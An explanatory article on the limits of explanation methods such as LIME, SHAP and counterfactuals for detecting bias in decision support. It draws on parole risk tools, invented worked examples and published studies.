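# The limits of explanation methods for detecting and reducing bias in decision support

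## How can a decision support system be biased, and what are explanations meant to do about it?

A decision support system is software that gives a person a prediction or recommendation and leaves the final decision to them. Hospitals use these systems to identify patients who need extra care, employers to shortlist applicants, banks to assess loans, and armed forces to propose targets. Many use machine learning, in which a program adjusts a statistical model until its outputs match the records of past cases. The finished model may combine its inputs in ways that nobody, including its developers, can follow by reading it. Bias here means a systematic and unjustified difference in how a system treats groups of people, or in how well it works for them.

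Explanation methods, known collectively as explainable AI, give accounts of how a model arrived at its output. Many people expect these accounts to expose bias and help correct it. *Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) cites a survey of ethical guidelines for AI in which 26 of the 28 that address explainability also address fairness.

### A risk score in a parole hearing

In New York State, a parole board decides whether a prisoner may leave prison before their sentence ends. The board receives an assessment from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates, among other things, how likely the prisoner is to reoffend. State regulations require the board to use these scores as a guide but allow it to depart from them. If it does so to refuse release, it must name the scale concerned and give a reason specific to that prisoner.

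Yvette Green, in prison since a murder conviction in 1999, had low COMPAS risk scores when she came before the parole board in July 2022. The board denied her release and noted that it was departing from the scores, but did not say why. In *Green v Towns* (2024), the Supreme Court, New York County, set the decision aside and ordered a new hearing. The software estimates risk, the board decides and must explain its decision, and a court can review the board's reasons. The court did not need to consider how COMPAS had produced the low scores.

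Louisiana has abandoned this division of labour. ProPublica reported in April 2025 that, under a law in force since August 2024, prisoners whom a tool called TIGER rates as a moderate or high risk cannot go before the parole board. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had his parole hearing cancelled two months before its date because TIGER had rated him a moderate risk. The board could not weigh that rating against his clean disciplinary record. People can correct a biased score only where they still make the decision, as they do in New York.

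### Four sources of bias in the software, and one in its user

The most obvious source of bias is direct use of a protected attribute, a trait such as race, sex or disability on which decisions should not unjustly depend. In *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021) fitted a simple model to a public set of COMPAS records, with race among the inputs. In that model, being African American and being under 25 were the two traits that contributed most to a "high risk" label. Developers of real tools often leave such inputs out. However, direct use is not always unfair. Louisiana State University, whose researchers helped to build TIGER, reported in 2021 that it planned separate models for men and women because the two groups reoffend in different patterns. A model that ignored sex might well serve women worse.

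A tool that leaves out race can still be biased through proxies, which are inputs that are not protected attributes but correlate with one. TIGER uses work history and marijuana convictions. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, told ProPublica that Black people use illegal drugs at roughly the same rate as white people, but that police arrest them more often because their neighbourhoods are more heavily policed. A drug conviction therefore brings some information about race into the score, and a thin work record brings in information about where someone grew up. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023), a study of several American risk tools that use neither race nor gender as an input, starts from the same warning.

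A subtler source of bias is the training labels, the recorded outcomes that a model is built to predict. A parole board cares about future crime, but the records hold only arrests and convictions. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on how people behave, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. Yet a model that uses neighbourhood as an input will give that person the higher score, which is right as a forecast of arrest but wrong as a forecast of crime.

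From this they derive a rule for when to drop an input. If, with the other inputs held fixed, an input correlates positively with the recorded label and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse, a standard linear model predicts the true outcome better without it. But developers can compute only the correlation with the recorded label. They have to estimate the correlation with the true outcome from assumptions about crimes that nobody recorded. Health systems face the same difficulty when they want to find the sickest patients, because they often train models on medical spending, which also reflects who gets treatment.

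Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, trace most of the bias in COMPAS to records that reflect an unequal society fairly accurately. They estimate that Black people received risk scores 12% to 19% higher than others with similar criminal histories and other recorded traits. Common models trained on those data widened the difference.

Finally, a model can perform poorly on a group about which it has little data. Alikhademi and colleagues give the example of a bank that refused loans to minorities and so has too few records of minority borrowers to show that they would have repaid. It is easy to wrongly blame a lack of data for lower accuracy. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that a simple model of the COMPAS data was right for 89% of non-Black people and only 81% of Black people, but Black defendants outnumber white ones in those data,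 so a shortage of records is unlikely to explain the gap. A shortage is a more likely explanation for Hispanic people, for whom the model was right 82% of the time, compared with 88% for everyone else.

All four faults are in the software. The person using it may add another, automation bias, which is the tendency to favour a machine's advice over other evidence. This does harm when it leads to overreliance, which means following the advice when it is wrong. Former members of Louisiana's parole board told ProPublica that, even before the new law, some of their colleagues refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high score. That may have been a considered policy rather than automation bias, but a prisoner wrongly given such a score would be refused parole either way. Other members were more sceptical. At a 2021 hearing, one asked Alonzo Allen, a prisoner rated a moderate risk, whether the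 instrument might be wrong. Allen thought it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him.

### Measuring the gap between groups

Judging whether a system is biased against a group requires a measure of bias. The simplest is demographic parity, which holds when the system gives a certain output at the same rate in each group. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write it as P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), where Ŷ is the model's output and A is the protected attribute. For a risk score, this means the same share of each group gets the label "high risk".

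Demographic parity ignores whether the labels turned out to be correct, but two error rates take this into account. The false positive rate is the share of people labelled high risk among those who were *not* later rearrested. The false negative rate is the share of people labelled low risk among those who *were* rearrested. A group gap is the difference between two groups in any such rate, so the term means little unless the rate is specified.

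Take an invented example. A tool scores 100 prisoners in each of two groups, the board releases all of them, and two years later someone checks who has been rearrested. (The release matters: nobody can observe what a prisoner who stayed inside would have done.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, rearrested | 34 | 22 |
| High risk, not rearrested | 6 | 18 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 6 | 18 |
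| Low risk, not rearrested | 54 | 42 |
| **Share labelled high risk** | 40 of 100 = 40% | 40 of 100 = 40% |
| **False positive rate** | 6 of 60 = 10% | 18 of 60 = 30% |
| **False negative rate** | 6 of 40 = 15% | 18 of 40 = 45% |

The tool satisfies demographic parity exactly. But it labels three in ten of the people in group B who are not rearrested as dangerous, compared with one in ten in group A, and it misses far more of the people in group B who are rearrested. Because 40 people in each group were rearrested, a difference in rearrest rates cannot explain these errors. The tool is worse in group B at distinguishing people who will be rearrested from those who won't, which could happen if its developers had few records of that group.

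Real systems can show the same disagreement between measures. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) checked COMPAS scores against two years of later records. The predictions were right about equally often for white defendants (59%) and Black defendants (63%), but the false positive rate was higher for Black defendants (45% versus 23%) and the false negative rate was higher for white defendants (48% versus 28%).

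Whether that amounts to bias is a matter of long dispute. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that such gaps follow directly from applying a score that is equally predictive for both groups to groups with different rates of reoffending. The reason is an identity that ties the rates together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the share of the group that is rearrested, and v is the share of high-risk labels that are correct. Suppose that in both groups 60% of high-risk labels are correct and the tool misses 40% of the people who are rearrested. If 50% of one group and 30% of the other are rearrested, their false positive rates are 40% and 17% respectively. When rearrest rates differ between groups, a developer cannot equalise v, FNR and FPR all at once unless prediction is perfect.

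Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested, so the difference in "reoffending" may be partly a product of policing. This objection is serious, but it applies to every error rate in this section as well as to the defence of COMPAS, because if the label is biased, a false positive rate computed from it is biased too. Demographic parity avoids the problem by ignoring outcomes, which is also its weakness.

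Chance can also produce gaps between groups, especially when there are few cases. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 lay people to make parole decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the model's supposed ethnic bias. The average gap in false positive rates between Black and white candidates, ignoring its direction, fell from 40 percentage points to 20 and then to 17. But each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart. In the decisions made alone, each participant's rate for each race was based on only two cases. An unbiased participant who decided by tossing a coin would show average gaps of about 38, 27 and 20 points in the same design. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged the effect of the unequal numbers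 to be non-significant, but the coin-toss figures suggest that it could account for most of the fall.

### The kinds of explanation

Explanations are supposed to show where in the model a measured gap comes from, since the measurement alone does not. The main kinds of explanation follow.

- Some models are simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules or a logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results. They need not be less accurate: on the COMPAS records, Alikhademi and colleagues got 74.5% from a logistic regression and 73.8% from a deep neural network.
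- Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. The best-known methods are LIME and SHAP, the latter based on the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. For one person in the COMPAS records, LIME put the high-risk label down to more than four prior offences, the length of a jail stay and not being over 45.
- Heat maps colour the parts of an image, say a chest X-ray, that most affected the output.
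- A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision: with two fewer arrests, this prisoner would have had a low score.
- Explanation by similar examples sets the case beside earlier cases that the model treats alike.
- Stated reasoning is the text in which a language model writes out reasons before or with its answer.
- Analysis of a model's internals examines the numbers inside a neural network as it runs, for instance to find out whether some of them track a person's sex although nobody entered it.

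Attributions, heat maps and counterfactuals are usually post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. They often simplify the model, so they may not always agree with it. How often they do is called their fidelity.

### The assumed path to a fairer outcome

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviews 175 articles from 2016 onwards and sorts their claims about how explanations benefit fairness into seven types. The broadest is that explanations help to achieve fairness, without specifying which kind or for whom. Three more are that explanations let people report on whether a model meets formal measures like those above, find the source of a failure, and reduce it. According to the last three, which concern people's own views, explanations inform human judgements of fairness, make a system seem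 fairer, and let people adjust a system to their own idea of fairness.

These promises differ, because a system can seem fairer without being fairer. Deck and colleagues suggest that explanations should lead people to see a system as fair only when it is. Otherwise a company could use explanations to make an unfair model look fair, a practice known as fairwashing. Deck and colleagues also found many of the claims vague. One much-cited review describes explainability as the capacity to "reach and guarantee fairness", and for the broadest claim they list 17 supporting articles and only two critical ones. Other articles assume without argument that any reliance on a protected attribute is unfair, or claim more than the methods can deliver. For example, a low attribution for race does not establish demographic parity, since the model may rely on proxies for race.

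Of the 175 articles, 84 tested methods on data, 76 were conceptual, and only 29 studied human subjects (some did more than one of these). The quantitative studies among the 29 mostly measured perceptions of fairness, so the articles offer little support for claims about what happens when people, such as members of a parole board, act on an explanation.

Spelled out, the hope that an explanation will make decisions fairer rests on five assumptions, each of which needs the one before it:

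1. The explanation is true to the model.
2. It shows the bias.
3. The person who reads it notices the bias.
4. That person corrects the decision.
5. The corrected decisions are fairer as a whole.

Any link can fail even when the earlier ones hold. Suppose a risk score counts drug convictions too heavily, to the disadvantage of Black prisoners. A simplified explanation may leave drug convictions out. An accurate one may list them with a large weight without showing that they correlate with race. Even if the explanation shows this, a board member with forty files to read may overlook it or may think drug convictions are a sensible thing to count. A member who does see the problem cannot tell from the explanation how much lower the score should be, and may follow the score anyway. Or the board may respond by releasing more Black prisoners without considering which of them the score misjudged.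 That could equalize release rates but leave error rates as unequal as those of groups A and B. Even if each link held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

In *On the Relationship Between Explanations, Fairness Perceptions, and Decisions*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2022) described a similar path from explanations to fair decisions, which runs through people's perceptions of whether the model is fair. They called the tie between model and explanation "brittle" because one can explain the same model in many ways, even honestly. They worry that a misleading explanation makes people think a model is fairer than it is, and so follow recommendations they ought to override. They found studies of how explanations affect perceptions, how explanations affect reliance, and how reliance affects fairness, but none that examined the whole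 path.

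## What does an explanation show about how a model reached its decision?

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods build an explanation from a model's outputs on many cases, most of them invented. They don't examine the model's internal workings, so they can explain any model, however complicated. But the explanation depends on which cases the method generates and how it summarizes the outputs, and the three methods differ in both.

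### LIME and the meaning of fidelity

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Suppose a bank's model has refused a loan applicant. LIME then works as follows:

1. It makes thousands of variants of the applicant by altering some of the inputs at random.
2. It runs the bank's model on every variant and records the outputs.
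3. It gives each variant a weight, which is larger the more closely the variant resembles the applicant.
4. It selects a few inputs, say five, and fits a linear model of those inputs to the recorded outputs, with the heavily weighted variants counting most.

The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

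where f is the bank's model, the sum runs over the variants z, and π(z) is each variant's weight. The limit on the number of inputs keeps g short enough to read.

Such an explanation can reveal a flaw that a model's accuracy does not. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that sorted online posts into "atheism" and "Christianity" and was right 94% of the time. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. That word appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism. But a reader still had to recognize that "Posting" was a bad reason, and a proxy for race or sex is rarely so obvious.

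For yes-or-no decisions, fidelity is the share of cases on which the explanation and the model give the same answer. For scores, the weighted sum above measures fidelity, and a smaller sum means higher fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for local fidelity, meaning agreement near the case in question, and note that an input that matters there may not matter elsewhere. Even local fidelity can fail if the model's output is highly nonlinear among close variants of the applicant, because no linear explanation will match it well. A longer explanation would usually fit better, but nobody can understand hundreds of coefficients.

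High average fidelity can also hide low fidelity for a minority. Suppose 90% of applicants belong to a majority group, and the explanation agrees with the model for 98% of them but for only 68% of the other applicants. Its overall fidelity is still 95%. Popoola and Sheppard give a reason to expect such differences. LIME's results vary most for people whose combinations of inputs are rare in the data, and members of minorities more often have such combinations.

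### SHAP

SHAP starts from a baseline, the model's average output over some reference set of people, and divides up the difference between that baseline and the output for one person. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe the procedure as revealing the person's inputs one at a time. After each input, SHAP works out what output to expect given everything revealed so far, and credits the change to the input just revealed. An input's credit usually depends on when its turn comes, so SHAP goes through every possible order and takes the average. That average is the Shapley value:

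φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in expected output when input i becomes known too. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

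The values of all the inputs add up to the model's output for the person minus the baseline. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output by adding up contributions, only this one has that property, gives no credit to an input absent from the case, and never lowers an input's credit when the model changes so that the input contributes more. Ten inputs can be added in 3,628,800 different orders, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

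The formula does not specify how to calculate v(S), such as which ages to average over when a person's income is known but their age is not. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two methods. Observational SHAP averages over the ages of people with that income, which keeps the correlations in the data. Interventional SHAP averages over everyone's ages, whatever their income, which breaks the correlations. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP as observational, but then simplified the calculation by assuming that inputs are independent, which amounts to the interventional version. Interventional SHAP is now widely used, but it runs the model on people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of work experience.

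### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earned £30,000, was refused a loan, and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. To produce such a statement, software looks for the smallest change v to the inputs x that alters the decision:

minimise the size of v, subject to decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

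The software tries changes, runs the model on each altered case, and keeps a small change that alters the decision. Someone has to decide what "small" means, for instance whether £15,000 more income is a bigger change than five more years in a job. Most programs search by rules of thumb and cannot guarantee that they have found the smallest change. Wachter and colleagues think it is often better to offer several counterfactuals, since the smallest change may be one the applicant cannot make.

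A counterfactual explanation describes the associations a model relies on, which may be false. If a model treats Capricorns as more trustworthy, it can be correct to explain that a rejected applicant would have got the loan if they had been born in January, even though a birth date is an absurd reason to lend.

### A model that approves by neighbourhood

Even a perfectly accurate explanation may reveal little about bias. In an invented example, a town has two zones and two groups of equal size, A and B. Zone 1 is home to 80% of group A and 20% of group B. A lender's model approves everyone in zone 1 and nobody else, so group A's approval rate is 60 percentage points higher than group B's.

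For an approved member of group A, the model's output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 between zone and group. The inputs can be revealed in only two orders. The table gives the expected output at each stage.

| Order | Breaking correlations | Keeping correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Zone, then group | 0.5 → 1 → 1: zone +0.5, group 0 | 0.5 → 1 → 1: zone +0.5, group 0 |
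| Group, then zone | 0.5 → 0.5 → 1: group 0, zone +0.5 | 0.5 → 0.8 → 1: group +0.3, zone +0.2 |
| **Average** | **zone +0.5, group 0** | **zone +0.35, group +0.15** |

The two versions differ only when group comes first. If SHAP keeps correlations, learning that someone belongs to group A raises their expected chance of approval from 0.5 to 0.8, because most of group A lives in zone 1. If it breaks them, knowing the person's group doesn't help predict their zone, so their expected chance of approval stays at 0.5.

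The zero is correct because the model never uses group, and the +0.15 is correct because group predicts the output anyway. But no number in the bottom row equals the gap in approval rates, which is 0.6.

The version that breaks correlations cannot detect the gap. Suppose half of each group lived in zone 1. The approval rates would then be equal, but an approved member of group A would still get zone +0.5 and group 0, the same explanation as with the 60-point gap.

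The version that keeps correlations does respond to the gap, but its credit scores don't reveal the gap's size. If we add a third input that always matches zone, such as the catchment area of the local school, group comes first in only a third of the orders instead of half, so its credit falls from 0.15 to 0.10, even though the model still approves exactly the same people. Popoola and Sheppard argue more generally that when inputs such as ZIP code and race are correlated, SHAP may split the credit in a way that is technically correct but misleading about where the discrimination comes from.

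A counterfactual explanation does no better. Everyone the lender refuses gets the same true statement, that they would have been approved in zone 1. The statement doesn't mention group, so a reader can't tell from it that four times as many members of group B as of group A receive it.

Chen and colleagues argue from three experiments that the choice between two versions of SHAP, one that keeps correlations between inputs and one that breaks them, depends on the purpose. Using data from a peer-to-peer lender, they changed applicants' inputs to the average one by one, starting with those SHAP weighted most heavily. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the version that breaks correlations, so that version is better for someone who wants to know how to get a loan. In a search for genes that affect a simulated drug response, the version that keeps correlations found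 more of the right genes. But on data from a health survey of 25,535 people, the same version gave importance to body mass index in a model that did not use it.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) treats credit for an unused input as misleading, using a two-input example much like the zones. But such credit may be just what someone looking for proxies needs. Chen and colleagues say it could expose a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive trait, but add that an ordinary check of correlations would too.

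### One output is not a comparison between groups

An attribution describes one output relative to a baseline, whereas bias is a difference between groups. Detecting bias therefore requires recording each person's group and comparing many outputs across groups.

Jain, Ravula and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, proposed concluding that a model satisfies demographic parity, meaning equal approval rates, if the protected attribute's SHAP values, ignoring sign, average close to zero across people. The zone model is a counterexample if SHAP breaks correlations. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, found a counterexample that works whether or not SHAP breaks correlations. In their example, a model's score equals an input that takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the protected attribute is the square of that input. One group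 therefore has scores of −1 or 1, and the other has −2 or 2. Both groups average zero, so knowing a person's group never changes their expected score, and group gets a SHAP value of zero for everyone. Yet a lender that approved scores above 1.5 would approve half of one group and none of the other.

Mougan and colleagues also proved that the shortcut is exact for a linear model whose inputs are independent of each other. But in that case there are no proxies, which are the main reason a test is needed.

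One method compares explanations across whole groups. It computes the Shapley values of the unprotected inputs for many people, then trains a second model to predict each person's group from those values. If no such model can do better than chance, the two groups have the same distribution of explanations, and therefore the same distribution of outputs. The reverse does not hold, because the original model may treat two groups differently in ways that cancel out in its outputs.

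In the zone example, the version that breaks correlations gives zone an average of +0.3 in group A and −0.3 in group B. The difference of 0.6 equals the full gap in approval rates, so the whole gap passes through zone. But the calculation requires everyone's output and group, and anyone who has those can find the gap by counting approvals. Explanations help here to find the source of a gap that is already suspected.

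### The training labels never enter the calculation

An explanation method needs the model, the case and sometimes a reference set of people. It doesn't use the recorded outcomes the model learned from. LIME, for instance, fits a linear model to the outputs of the model being explained and doesn't compare those outputs with the actual outcomes.

At one hypothetical bank, borrowers in zone 2 have often failed to repay. At another, staff disliked zone 2 and for years marked its applicants as bad risks without lending to them. If each bank trains a model on its own records, both models may learn to approve applicants from zone 1 and refuse those from zone 2. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual search will then give identical explanations at both banks. Someone has to find out how the staff made the records to tell which are fair.

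Even an accurate estimate of how much neighbourhood affected a parole tool's prediction cannot show whether the arrests the tool learned to predict are a fair measure of crime.

### An impossibility theorem

In the zone example, a reader could at least safely conclude from the explanation that zone had raised the output. With more complicated models, even that kind of conclusion may be wrong. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to know how a model behaves near a particular case, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score.

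Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the reference set. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference case to the case in question. LIME does not have both, so the theorem does not apply to it.

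The data and the model must also meet certain conditions. The input must vary continuously around the case, and the reference set must include some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that behave in either of the two ways near the case and follow simple combinations of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models do not.

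Under these conditions, whatever rule the user applies to the attributions,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the chance of correctly answering "raises" when a higher income raises the score, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly answering "lowers" when it lowers the score. Both are for the worst case among the possible models. Someone who ignores the attributions can score 0.5 on each by tossing a coin, or 0 for specificity and 1 for sensitivity by always answering "lowers". Bilodeau and colleagues use "random guessing" to mean that no way of reading the attributions guarantees a better combination of the two than people can achieve without looking at them.

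In a model with a single input, completeness forces the attribution to equal the output minus the average output. If income is the only input, an applicant's score is 0.6 and the average is 0.5, income gets +0.1 whether the score rises or falls as income increases from its present level. With more inputs, one can similarly hold the model's behaviour near the case fixed and change it further away until the attribution takes any chosen value. So a positive attribution doesn't imply that more of the input would raise the score, and a zero attribution doesn't imply that the input has no effect.

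This is a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on models trained in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. On the tables, LIME and the model's plain slope sometimes did much better, perhaps because the networks had learned fairly simple patterns. On images, every method was close to guessing. Eight datasets is a small sample, but the results give little reason to think the worst cases are rare.

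Repeated queries to the model can do better because they directly measure whether small changes in an input affect the output. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for how many queries are needed, which assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change. If a user wants to detect whether changing an input by up to 5% can move the output by 1%, and the output can change no faster than the input, then five random queries find such an effect 92% of the time and never give a false positive. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several inputs change together. When ten inputs do, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to detect the effect more than 90% of the time.

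A paired-input test applies the same idea to bias by running the model on two cases that differ only in one trait. Even this test would miss the problem in the zone example, because changing only a person's group never changes the zone model's output.

### When is an explanation informative?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, use a much weaker standard. They ask whether an explanation of one decision reveals anything about the model's other decisions. Before receiving the explanation, a user knows the kind of model in use and its output for one case, and many models fit that description. The explanation rules out some of them. It is informative if it also rules out at least one pattern of outputs on a large enough random sample of other cases.

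Whether a method passes depends mainly on how complicated the model could be. Günther and colleagues studied SHAP, counterfactuals, gradients and anchors. Gradients measure how the model's output responds to small changes in a case's inputs. An anchor is a rule such as "income above £40,000 and no missed payments", together with the share of people satisfying the rule who get the same decision.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
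|---|---|---|
| SHAP (breaking correlations) | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known limit on depth |
| Gradient | Smooth functions in general, even with a limit on the slope | Functions with limits on both the slope and how fast it changes |
| Counterfactual, not certain to be the closest | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees with a known limit on depth; functions with a limit on the slope, if the user also gets the score at the counterfactual |
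| Counterfactual, certain to be the closest | | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees with a known limit on depth; trees of any depth, if the rule has no exceptions |

The closest counterfactual works well as an explanation because it guarantees that every case nearer to the applicant gets the same decision as the applicant. The counterfactuals that software finds in practice usually lack this guarantee. They show the decision for only one other case, and cases very similar to that one might get a different decision.

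Collecting more explanations doesn't help. Günther and colleagues proved that the methods that fail for one explanation also fail for any finite number of them, because a sufficiently complicated model can fit each explanation through a change in its behaviour in a tiny region. Their standard is strict because it counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. Many explanations might still make some models much less likely than others, a possibility Günther and colleagues leave for future work.

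The positive results are weaker than they look. Any tree a bank uses has finite depth, so its SHAP values can be informative, but only to someone who knows the depth limit. Even then, they may reveal very little. The proof for trees of depth K relies on samples of about 2^K cases, or more than a million at depth 20. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. They consider uninformative explanations acceptable for exploring data or debugging code, but a problem in high-stakes decisions, where people expect to rely on them.

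They conjecture that a model can have useful explanations of this kind for every case only if it is already simple. If they are right, these explanations work best for models that are simple enough for people to read directly.

### Why methods disagree about the same decision

Data scientists often find that two methods explain the same output differently. In interviews by Krishna and colleagues (2022) for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 84% of participants said they met such disagreements in their everyday work. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) argue in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* that often neither method has made a mistake, because a complicated model has no single "true internal reason" for its output.

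Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. For the approved member of group A, a linear fit like LIME's would give zone a weight of 1, since moving from zone 2 to zone 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. SHAP gives zone +0.5 or +0.35. All three figures are correct, because LIME measures how much the output changes with the input, while SHAP measures the input's share of the difference between this output and the average output.

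Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to choices that users seldom see, including how the method defines an absent input and which reference set it compares the case with. The choice of reference set can change an attribution greatly. With the whole town as the reference set, SHAP without correlations gives zone +0.5. If the lender uses only group A, where the average output is 0.8, zone gets +0.2, and if it uses only group B, zone gets +0.8. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret without its reference set.

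Some of the disagreement is due to chance, because LIME generates its variants at random and can give a different answer each time. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared LIME and SHAP on models in which age was grouped into bands. LIME's results for the same person varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. When the grouping changed the predicted probability, SHAP's attribution for age tended to change with it (a correlation of 0.42 to 0.76), while LIME's barely did (about 0.10). LIME's weak response may be because it measures a slope, which doesn't reflect changes in the general level of the output, or because random variation hid a real effect. The experiment could not distinguish between these possibilities.

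Some methods also introduce biases of their own. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained language models to classify strings of 20 full stops and commas that they had labelled at random, so there was nothing to learn. The explanations should have picked out every position and both marks about equally often, but a plain gradient method picked out the first position far more often than the others. Integrated gradients was more even across positions but picked out full stops more often than commas. The patterns also varied with the model and with the random numbers used to start its training. A user who saw only the explanations might well have mistaken these patterns for facts about the data.

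Even a single method can give different explanations for models that make the same decisions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different kinds of models whose predictions agreed and found that their attributions could differ. In the zone example, a model that used school catchment areas instead of zones would approve exactly the same people, but SHAP without correlations would give all the credit to catchment areas.

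Counterfactual explanations differ just as widely from one program to another. Goethals and colleagues took one refused applicant from a set of Australian credit records and ran a range of counterfactual programs. One found no explanation, and the others produced eight different ones. In one explanation, having a bank account would have been enough for approval, and in another, having more investments would have been enough. A third changed all fourteen inputs, including the applicant's sex. Whether sex appears in the explanation therefore depends on which program the lender runs, and a lender that wanted to hide the role of sex in its decisions could choose a program that leaves it out.

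Explanation methods can agree because they share an assumption, so their agreement doesn't rule out bias. *XALIGN* (2026), a tool for comparing explanations, found that two forms of SHAP and LIME gave similar accounts of some inputs in a set of German credit records, such as the length and size of the loan, but not always of others. It treats agreement as a sign that a result doesn't depend on one technique, which is reasonable. But in the zone example, LIME and SHAP without correlations both give group exactly zero, even though the lender approves 80% of one group and 20% of the other.

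## Can developers use explanations to find and remove bias?

Developers can do more with explanations than a parole board can, because they can compare thousands of them, change the inputs to see what happens, and retrain the model if they find a fault. Some of the best evidence that this works comes from medicine, where explanations have revealed that some accurate models relied on patterns they should not have used.

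### A priest's visit and marks on X-rays

Deasy, Liò and Ercole (2019), in *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series*, built a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die in hospital. They trained it on the records of more than 45,000 American patients, using all 13,233 kinds of entry that staff had made. When the model had 48 hours of data and was used to compare a patient who died with one who survived, it gave the patient who died a higher risk in 86% of pairs. The model weights the entries as part of its calculation, so it produces its own ranking of their importance. Resuscitation instructions, the assignment of consent to a next of kin and a visit from a priest all strongly predicted death.

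Records of religious visits show that staff or family already expect the patient to die. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) points out that if patterns of religious visiting changed, a model relying on these records could misjudge patients' chances of survival and lead doctors to act too slowly or unnecessarily.

Deasy and colleagues had worried that a model with access to every record would pick up giveaways of this kind, and the link between a priest's visit and a high risk of death is easy to understand. Other entries were harder to interpret. In the 13th hour of one patient's stay, the model gave a high rank to a note that he had no known drug allergies, and Deasy and colleagues could not explain why.

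DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, also had reason for suspicion before they looked at any explanation. Many published models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays had learned from positive images from one source and negative images from another, so a model could use any consistent difference between the sources to tell them apart. DeGrave and colleagues trained models in the same way, on 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

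Heat maps then helped the researchers find the cause. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the letters that radiographers use to mark a patient's left or right side, which looked different in the two sources. To check, they swapped these letters between positive and negative images. This changed the models' outputs more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

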